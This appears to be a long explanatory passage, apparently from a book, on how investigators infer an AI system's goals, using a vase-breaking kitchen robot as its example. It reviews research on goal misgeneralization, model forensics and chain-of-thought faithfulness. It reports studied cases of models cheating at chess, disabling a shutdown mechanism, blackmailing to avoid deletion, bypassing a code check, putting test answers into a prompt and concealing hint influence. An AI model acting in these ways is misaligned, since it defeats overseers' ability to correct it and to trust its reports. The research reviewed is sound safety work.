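Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate both the planner and the reward, and by that measure the contrived explanations are among the simplest. Any pair that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and the contrived pairs contain hardly anything else. A realistic account of a person needs more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay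 for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to include that difference and many others like it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived pairs are close to the simplest in a reasonable programming language, though "reasonable" has no agreed definition. They only conjecture that the realistic pair is more complex. Without relying on that conjecture, they also show that reversing both the goal and the way of choosing actions in any explanation, however realistic, leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. For example, a robot that wants the vase whole and chooses well behaves exactly like one that wants the vase broken and always chooses the action that serves that goal worst. The second description takes barely more code than the first, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

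Something like this could happen in real software. One programmer might mistakenly type a minus sign in the reward formula, and another might type one in the line that selects the highest score. Their robots would behave the same way in every kitchen, so nobody watching could tell which programmer had made which mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens, and she calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter and seduce Bob by letting him win a lot, and think, based on his confident play, that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. Anyone who could read her program would know which version she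 was, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stood for that.

To infer a robot's goal from its behaviour, the investigator needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and she can't deduce them from observation. The calculation with three explanations already relied on one, that a robot trying to break a vase would usually succeed. Without it, three broken vases fit a robot that is trying to protect vases and is terrible at it just as well as one that is trying to break them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, because they often agree when they judge one another's motives.

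Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent usually chooses well and makes mistakes at random. A worn elbow that always drifts left breaks this assumption, and an observer using such a method might conclude that the robot prefers the left side of the counter. Assumptions about the planner are safer when engineers wrote it themselves, as with software that scores several movements and picks the best. Only the reward is then unknown. According to earlier work summarised by Arghal and colleagues, identifying a goal from behavioural experiments would require an agent that sees everything, maximises its utility perfectly and carries its goal over perfectly to new surroundings, and an observer who can design those surroundings. Arghal and colleagues think agents based on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

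The owner can tolerate some of this ambiguity. If two explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, they also make the same prediction about whether the robot will break a vase tomorrow. The ambiguity matters to an engineer who wants to replace the planner, because the change would make the robot gentle with vases if one explanation is true and dangerous to them if the other is.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

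More modestly, the investigator can also ask how much a supposed goal helps her predict what the robot does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer with no theory would give each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who thinks that the mouse wants cheese but is a little unreliable would give the cheese's direction 0.8. The score is the average gain in the logarithm of the predicted probability:

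$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. "Maximum entropy" refers to how MacDermott and colleagues allow for an unreliable mouse. For each level of success the mouse could achieve, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, assuming as little as possible about the mouse beyond its goal. They then use the level that best predicts the mouse's behaviour.

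This could help with the vase if the recordings covered many evenings and the vase stood in different places. A robot that couldn't see the vase would go towards it no more often than by chance and score about 0 for the vase's position. A robot that was after the vase would score well above 0, but so would one that carefully avoided it, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and that a minus sign could be added to mark avoidance.

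The score is less useful for telling means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the final outcome. If pushing the vase helps the robot get the plate only by clearing the route, the robot will score at least as high for clearing the route as for getting the plate.

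Watching a robot can also make its goal look narrower than it is. In a simulated 4-by-10 grid, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent travel along a cliff in a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. They widened the target from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the target. But when they let an algorithm search for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its goal seemed to be only those squares. Similarly, a robot that is free to put plates in any cupboard but always uses the closest would seem to prefer that one.

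MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. The security recording would not be enough, because calculating the score requires running different policies in the robot's surroundings, or at least in a simulation of them. The score also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. If she chooses the robot's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, which shows only that the robot wanted to move exactly as it moved. If she leaves out what the robot is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

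### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such score can be objective. They start with a mouse in a world without cheese. Every route is as good as any other, so random wandering looks the same as a search for cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. This objection seems weak. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, and 0 is a reasonable score when behaviour provides no evidence either way.

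Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. The kitchen robot might want to get rid of this vase, all vases or everything on the counter, and one evening's film fits all three. Film from more evenings can rule some of these out, for instance if it shows the robot leaving the fruit bowl alone. But the investigator can always think of a finer distinction that she hasn't tested, such as one between glass vases and china ones.

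Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. These difficulties matter more for a robot working among people who are trying to keep out of its way than for one working near a vase, which doesn't move.

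Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They suggest simulating agents in realistic surroundings and observing how the agents behave, without claiming to detect a goal. For example, a robot's maker could run its software in thousands of simulated kitchens and count the breakages. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that such simulations may go out of date as people start using the machines differently.

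They discuss one reply themselves, that a rough measure can still be useful even though goals may be elusive in theory. They are open to this if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. MacDermott and colleagues had already described their score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and had warned that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. The investigator chooses whether to ask about vases or about everything on the counter, but anyone with the same data and the same model of the kitchen can then check her score.

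Arghal and colleagues take the criticism as a reason to look inside the network as well. They add that poor performance may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. Their language model made a smaller share of optimal moves as the mazes grew larger and had more walls, although its task stayed the same. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a possible remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could have managed. In the kitchen, this would mean finding out whether the arm can get round a vase before asking why it didn't.

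### Counting the vases that survived

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", and the story became famous as evidence that an ape could combine words to make new meanings. She might instead have been signing for the water and then for the bird.

The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, but he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. When he analysed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace asked whether the chimpanzees had just learned that a lot of signing brought food sooner. The trainers had made the same mistake as the crowds who admired Clever Hans,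 a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, use this history to criticise research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. They argue that many of the studies published by then relied on striking anecdotes and did not test a *null hypothesis*, a more ordinary explanation of the same behaviour. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. In one study, language models played chess against a powerful program and some cheated. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they may just have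 been bad moves.

A video of a robot smashing a vase is an anecdote of the same kind, and few people post videos of evenings when nothing broke. Leaving out those evenings can change the conclusion. Suppose the three broken vases came from ten evenings, and the robot left a vase standing on the other seven. With the earlier figures, the chance of sparing a vase is 0.7 for a robot that is clearing up fast but only 0.1 for one that wants to break it or can't see it. Including those seven evenings raises the probability of "clear up fast" from 0.37 to more than 0.9999, again assuming the evenings are independent.

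The owner can also cue the robot, as the trainers cued Nim. If she tests it by standing beside the vase and telling it not to touch the vase, she draws its attention to an object it might otherwise have ignored.

Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that one case is enough when people are worried about the worst that could happen. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The player may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and the opponent can find out which only by seeing whether it happens again. They also argue that accepting weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic would bias researchers' assessment of what is true. The robot's owner can judge how likely malice is separately from deciding what to do about it. After one broken vase, she can put the chance of malice at 3 per cent and still decide that this is too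 high to leave the robot alone with a baby.

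## Repeating the event with one thing changed

If the robot still works, the investigator can put another vase on the counter, give the same instruction and see what the arm does. Then she can change one thing and run the test again. For example, shining a lamp into the blind spot might distinguish a robot that can't see the vases from one that wants to break them, since the light should change only the first robot's behaviour. Counting collisions on film could not distinguish the two.

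The earlier odds were 1 to 5 for malice against a blind spot. Suppose that with the lamp on, a robot with a blind spot would hit the vase 5 per cent of the time, and a malicious one would still hit it 90 per cent of the time. A single hit under the lamp would raise the odds of malice to 3.6 to 1, while a miss would lower them to about 1 to 48.

### Securing the outcome in advance

The lamp test checks what the robot could see. To test its goal, the investigator can bring about the suspected goal before repeating the event, then check whether the robot still does the same thing.

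Ward and colleagues recognise that an outsider often can't find out the expected scores that their main definition compares. They therefore add a definition of *behavioural intention* that uses only what the agent does:

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M})\;\neq\;\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}})$$

Here M is a model of what affects what in the situation, and Γ gives the agent's policy in any version of that situation. In the long subscript, **Y**, π and **W** express the same guarantee as in the earlier inequality. The left side is what the robot does in the kitchen as it was, and the right side is what it does once somebody has guaranteed the outcome. If the two differ, and neither **Y** nor **W** contains anything superfluous, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome. The formula does not include the robot's utility.

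Ward and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, this verdict matches the one based on the agent's own scores. First, the agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it picks the best policy in the original situation and in every altered version of it. Second, it must switch from its original policy to the alternative when the two score the same.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing an outcome the fast action already causes does not change that action's score. If an optimal robot, one that always chooses the best action, switches to the alternative once the outcome is guaranteed, the alternative must then score at least as well as the fast action. By definition, the robot intended the outcome. Conversely, if the guarantee makes the alternative better, an optimal robot will switch to it. If the guarantee only makes the two actions equal, the robot might not switch, so the proof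 needs the rule about ties.

Ties can easily occur. In kitchen two, where the vase stood between the hand and the plate, removing the vase raised the careful action's score to 10, the same as the fast action's. A robot that prefers the fast action when scores tie would keep using it, and the test would fail to detect that it had pushed the vase aside as a means. The investigator could fix this by making careful movements half a second quicker in every run. The robot would still push through with the vase in place (10 against 6.5) but would switch to the careful action with the vase gone (10 against 10.5).

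The condition of robust optimality is harder to meet. A trained robot may act sensibly in kitchens like those it practised in but badly in one that an investigator has rearranged, so a change in its behaviour may just be a mistake. Ward and colleagues also concede that a very broad range of systems could have intentions under their definition, because many things adapt when their surroundings change. They consider the definition more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

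### A reply that changed for the wrong reason

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a great choice. When the question mentioned an apple, GPT-4 still hinted at a banana, so it was not just reacting to the name of any fruit. In another version, the instructions said the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", which is the result the test should give if "monkey" was a means to "banana".

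The test went less well when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused in the altered version, where the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour when the user already had the knowledge, the definition implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

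Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. In that case the teaching was unintentional, and the test failed because the researchers' model of the situation did not match GPT-4's. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the name "C-4" may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Ward and colleagues think the teaching may then have been intentional. But the refusal is poor evidence that it was, because GPT-4 seems to have responded to the word, not to the user no longer needing the lesson. A better edit would have had the user say they already had an English version, without naming the explosive.

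An investigator in a kitchen could make the same mistake. Suppose she wants to know whether the robot's goal was to produce broken glass, so she brings about that outcome herself by scattering pieces of a vase on the counter. If the arm stays still, its goal may already be met, or its software may stop the arm whenever the camera detects something sharp.

### Four changes to the kitchen

Suppose the recording shows the robot's forearm swinging out to the left and hitting the vase, and its hand then picking up a plate. The investigator puts an identical vase in the same place and confirms that the robot hits it again. She then makes four changes, restoring the original scene after each. The explanations predict different results.

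| Explanation | Take the vase away | Move it half a metre along the counter | Light the blind spot | Open a slightly quicker route that avoids the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the vase was the end | No swing | Arm goes after it | Hits it | Hits it |
| Pushing it aside was a means | No swing | Straight to the plate | Hits it | Takes the new route |
| Foreseen side effect of the quickest movement | Same swing | Same swing, misses | Hits it | Takes the new route |
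| Unforeseen side effect, vase hidden from the camera | Same swing | Same swing, misses | Goes round it | Takes the new route |
| Worn elbow | Same swing | Same swing, misses | Hits it | Swings wide there too |

If the vase is taken away, the route to the plate is clear, so a robot that swung its arm to clear the route and one that wanted to smash the vase both have no reason to swing. Moving the vase along the counter distinguishes the two, because only the robot that wants to smash it should follow it. The new route to the plate has to be slightly quicker than the old one, because a robot with two equally quick routes might take either. If a person was steering the arm on the night, these tests apply only if the same person takes the controls again.

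The table leaves out a robot that has only copied a demonstrator's habit of sweeping vases aside. Taking the vase away would stop the sweep, just as it would for a robot with a purpose. The investigator can tell the two apart by leaving the vase in place and taking away the plate. A robot that moves vases to get at plates should then leave the vase alone, while one with the habit should still sweep it aside.

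She can also vary the size of a change to measure how much the robot's scoring protects the vase. In kitchen two, where the robot loses a point for each second, a penalty of 3 points was too small to make it take a 4-second detour. If she rearranges the counter so that the detour takes only 2 seconds, the robot should go round. It should switch when the detour takes 3 seconds, and she can infer the size of the penalty from that. A robot whose reward ignores vases, or one that couldn't see the vase, would push through however short the detour became.

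An investigator needs to run each version of the scene several times. If the robot normally hits the vase in 30 per cent of runs, it will miss the vase in three consecutive runs about a third of the time, even if the investigator's change has had no effect. Still assuming no effect, it would miss in ten consecutive runs only about 3 per cent of the time.

### The coin at the end of the level

A similar experiment with a video game showed that a trained system can be good at reaching the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going right would earn the same reward. When they tested the agent on levels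 with the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but appears to pursue something other than the reward. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how probable the observed behaviour would be if an agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it came from a mechanism with no goal. The goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward and the first probability is higher. They calculated these probabilities in a simple gridworld.

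Moving the coin showed that the agent was not trying to reach the coin, but several other goals still fitted its behaviour, including reaching a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that the part of the network that chose moves had learned a different substitute goal from the part that estimated future reward.

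Counting coins alone would have shown very little, because a character running through a level often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent's behaviour in one level was more informative about its goal than the overall score. It reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it forever, with the coin visible behind it.

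Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to these results. Putting the coin in front of the agent guarantees that it can have the coin, but it still heads for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for going there. They add that a full test would have to check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible.

More varied training changed what the agents learned. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and their agent collected coins anywhere. By the behavioural test, this agent did intend to get the coin. This suggests that when training a kitchen robot, a few kitchens with vases in unusual places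 could matter more than thousands with vases against the wall.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned no reward. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake. A robot trained on crowded counters might likewise keep pushing objects aside after it has a clear path to the plate.

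Saying that the CoinRun agent "ignored" the coin may wrongly imply that the agent recognized it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for ways to make such an agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods based on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had already gone wrong, and further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin. Similarly, a kitchen robot whose training never made vases matter might not represent them. It would hit the vase in full light with a working camera, and its results in the table of four changes would match those of a robot that foresaw the breakage and carried on. An investigator would have to look inside the network or at its predictions to tell the two robots apart.

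### Removing one instruction

Researchers use the same approach on language-model agents, whose surroundings can be changed by editing a few sentences of text. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have more ordinary explanations. It was written to persuade readers that such explanations are common, so the ten cases can't show how often alarming behaviour has one.

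In one case, language models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, despite being instructed not to, and seemed to be trying to preserve themselves. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

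This is strong evidence that the ambiguity mattered. It also makes a strong drive for self-preservation unlikely, since a model with that drive would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification. A weak preference for staying switched on is harder to rule out, because a clear order might outweigh it even if a vague one didn't.

In another case, Hopman and colleagues studied Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 in a scenario where it could blackmail people who were threatening to delete it. The model did so in 86 per cent of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18 per cent without that instruction.

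The fall of 68 percentage points shows that the instruction caused most of the blackmail, but not what the blackmail was for. The instruction drew the model's attention to threats to its goals, and the model may have tried to avoid deletion because it was such a threat. The model also blackmailed someone in almost a fifth of runs without the instruction. Ward and colleagues' test would require a different edit, such as telling the model that the deletion has already been cancelled, and then checking whether it still blackmails anyone. Another result in the post weakens the self-preservation explanation. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed.

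A lower rate of harm can have more than one explanation. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) point out that a model may avoid a harmful action because it refuses, or because its response never reaches a resolution. Someone who counts only harmful actions would treat both as equally reassuring. Similarly, an investigator in a kitchen should record whether the robot's arm went round the vase or stopped halfway.

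Clarifying the situation does not always change what a model does. When the UK AI Security Institute investigated an attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (AISI, 2026), researchers edited the model's notes to make clear that its target was a real person. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model's attack rate did not fall.

### Misalignment or mistake

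Researchers call this kind of follow-up *model forensics* or *model incrimination*. *Why did my model do that* explains the need for it with an imaginary coding agent that has put a bug in the program monitoring it. The agent may be scheming against its developers or may have made an error, and the two need different fixes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising it.

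This distinction differs from the one between intended outcomes and side effects. A robot that knows its owner treasures the vase, and knocks it over to save 4 seconds, is misaligned even if the breakage is only a side effect. If a robot instead throws the vase away because it thinks "clear the counter" includes vases, it removes the vase on purpose but has misunderstood the instruction. An owner who asks whether the robot "meant it" may be asking about either distinction.

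*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, describes a two-step method and applies it in six test environments. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought for possible reasons for its behaviour, since the text can suggest explanations even when it is not a faithful record. They then test those explanations by changing the environment. Nobody knows the true reason for the model's behaviour in these cases, so the investigators look for agreement among several independent experiments.

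*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes in more detail a case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The investigators asked the model to add an automatic check for type errors, where a program uses the wrong kind of data, to a collection of code and then save its work. The code already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the model from saving. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check, and it bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

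If the model was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The investigators reduced the number of errors, and the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. Alternatively, the model might have misunderstood the task and thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have advised leaving them alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real. They use "motivation" to mean a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations, so their conclusion doesn't require the model to feel reluctant.

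The next experiment tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so this one was allowed to choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would reveal the shortcut. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors. This counts only somewhat against misalignment, because the model may have suspected a test, failed to understand what the choice meant, or been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up.

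Another experiment on the same model gave a less certain result. The investigators asked it to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, and gave it some problems to check its progress. It often wrote the answers to those problems into the prompt. When they made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped, and they concluded that the cause had been poor judgement, not deliberate cheating. But the repeated question also gives the model evidence that somebody objects to the practice. A model that was knowingly cheating might stop for that reason, much as GPT-4 stopped translating once the user mentioned C-4.

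### When a rerun misleads

These experiments used video games and software, where researchers can often return to the same starting point. A real kitchen is harder to reset. The robot's elbow joint may be warmer or more worn, the evening light has gone, and the manufacturer may have updated the network overnight. Even software agents can be difficult to rerun. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that investigators need at least the full message history and copies of the files, and that even these may not be enough if the agent was using a live outside service.

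Perfect records would not remove all uncertainty. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that identified randomness in a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. If a robot hits the vase in three of ten reruns, the investigator learns how it tends to behave in that scene, but the collision the owner saw may have had a different cause from those three.

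The machine may also behave differently because it recognises a test. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says it chose the main case studies for an audit from runs in which the model did not mention being in an evaluation. It adds that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness, and that simulated deployments never perfectly match real ones. Recognising a test can make behaviour worse as well as better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which bad action a test was looking for and took it on purpose. A household robot can be affected even if it suspects nothing, since strips of tape on the counter and a row of engineers may make the scene unlike any kitchen in its training.

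An edit can change more than the investigator intended. The lamp that lights the blind spot may cast a reflection on the vase, and the robot may steer around the reflection. To check, she could shine the lamp on an empty counter and see whether the arm's path changes. An edit can also be incomplete, for example if the lamp leaves half the vase in shadow.

Causes can also mask one another. Suppose a saucepan hides the vase, and the robot is in too much of a hurry to go round the vase even if it could see it. Removing the saucepan alone would not save the vase. Slowing the robot down wouldn't either, because it still couldn't see the vase. An investigator who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither factor mattered, although changing both would prevent the collision.

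Trying many changes carries the opposite risk, because almost any behaviour will stop under some combination of them. An investigator who keeps making changes until the robot leaves the vase intact can present the last one as the innocent explanation. To guard against this, she can write down what each explanation predicts before she runs the test, including predictions that would count against the explanation she favours.

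Failed predictions are harder to interpret than successful ones. If the robot doesn't follow the vase along the counter, it may have no interest in vases, or the new position may be out of its reach. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little after such a result unless they have good reason to think the test would have detected the suspected goal in a machine that had it.

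One way to test the method is to try it on a machine built to misbehave on purpose. The post describes a trial with two versions of a model that both send money to the wrong account while repaying a friend. One has secret instructions to pay an address that differs from the friend's by a single letter. The other is trying to pay the friend, but the investigators have replaced the friend's address with the wrong one everywhere in its text. A sound method should show that only the first model meant to send the money to the wrong account. The robot's manufacturer could run a similar test by training one spare robot to go after vases and giving another a blind spot. If the four changes to the kitchen don't reveal which robot is which, the owner has little reason to be reassured when her own robot passes.

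## What the machine says about its reasons

The owner could also ask the robot why it broke the vase. If the robot runs on a language model, it will probably give an answer that may sound sensible, such as "I was reaching for the plate and did not see the vase." That answer is useful evidence only if the robot would have been less likely to give it if something else had happened. If the robot gives the same apology after every breakage, the apology is not evidence of why this vase broke.

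An investigator may have three kinds of statements from a machine: an explanation requested after the machine acted, a chain of thought written beforehand, and a misconduct report that its developers trained it to make. The network produces each differently, so each can be wrong for a different reason.

### An explanation given afterwards

When the owner asks her question, the language model receives her words, the conversation so far and any record of the evening that the robot's software supplies. It then generates a likely reply, one word or part of a word at a time. This procedure doesn't require any information about the computation that moved the arm. The model has learned from human writing what people say after knocking something over, and it can produce the same words whether or not they apply to the robot.

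People do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, by working out what could plausibly have caused it. Such an explanation may still be right, since the plausible cause is often the real one.

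With a language model, researchers can also alter its internal activity to see whether its explanation changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's reply himself with a random word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model typically answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

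Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the pattern of internal activity that goes with "bread" to the network while it was reading the original sentence, before the planted reply. He had recorded this pattern earlier by asking the model to tell him about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the planted word less often. Adding a pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, and adding the right pattern only after the planted reply did not have this effect.

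The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, whereas a shopper could guess at her own motives without any access to what had gone on in her mind. But the model had not chosen "bread" in either version. When it accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. An investigator who read only the transcript would have seen the model confidently claim and explain an intention behind something it did not do.

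In another experiment Lindsey told the model that he might insert a concept and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Its reports were therefore good evidence of an insertion, but its denials were only weak evidence against one. In one trial Lindsey inserted "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything before adding, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

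Lindsey's definition of introspection includes a condition he calls *grounding*. A description of an internal state is grounded if it would have been different had the state been different. A model can describe itself accurately without meeting this condition, for example by calling itself a language model because it was trained to say so. The robot's statement "I did not see the vase" could likewise be true by luck.

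Self-reports are more accurate on some subjects. Lindsey describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to choose between options using randomly selected weights for each feature. The models could then report those weights without having seen their own choices. If this holds for robots, which nobody has shown, the owner might learn more by asking how the robot usually treats fragile objects than by asking why it hit this one.

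### Text written before the act

A chain of thought has an advantage over a later explanation because it can influence the answer. The model writes it first, and each new word depends on the words already written. But the answer can also depend directly on the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these as two routes, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. If the model took the shortcut, the written reasoning may be a reasonable argument for a conclusion the model reached another way.

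Researchers usually test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their test Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on a similar test, and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the training in reasoning.

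Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, but the rate depended heavily on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Share of switches in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
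| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The rate also varied across models, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. Judging the same responses by another method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Any single figure for the faithfulness of chains of thought therefore depends on which hints and which judging method were used.

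These rates can be used to estimate roughly how likely it is that a hint swayed the model when the model doesn't mention it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the hint did or did not sway the model, and assumes that the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If the model acknowledges 69.7 per cent of the hints that sway it, there is still a 23 per cent chance that an unmentioned hint swayed it. If it acknowledges only 35.5 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent.

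It also matters which text the investigator reads. In a cruder count based on keywords, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the admission, though they may just be leaving their working out of a short answer. In either case, the investigator needs the chain of thought.

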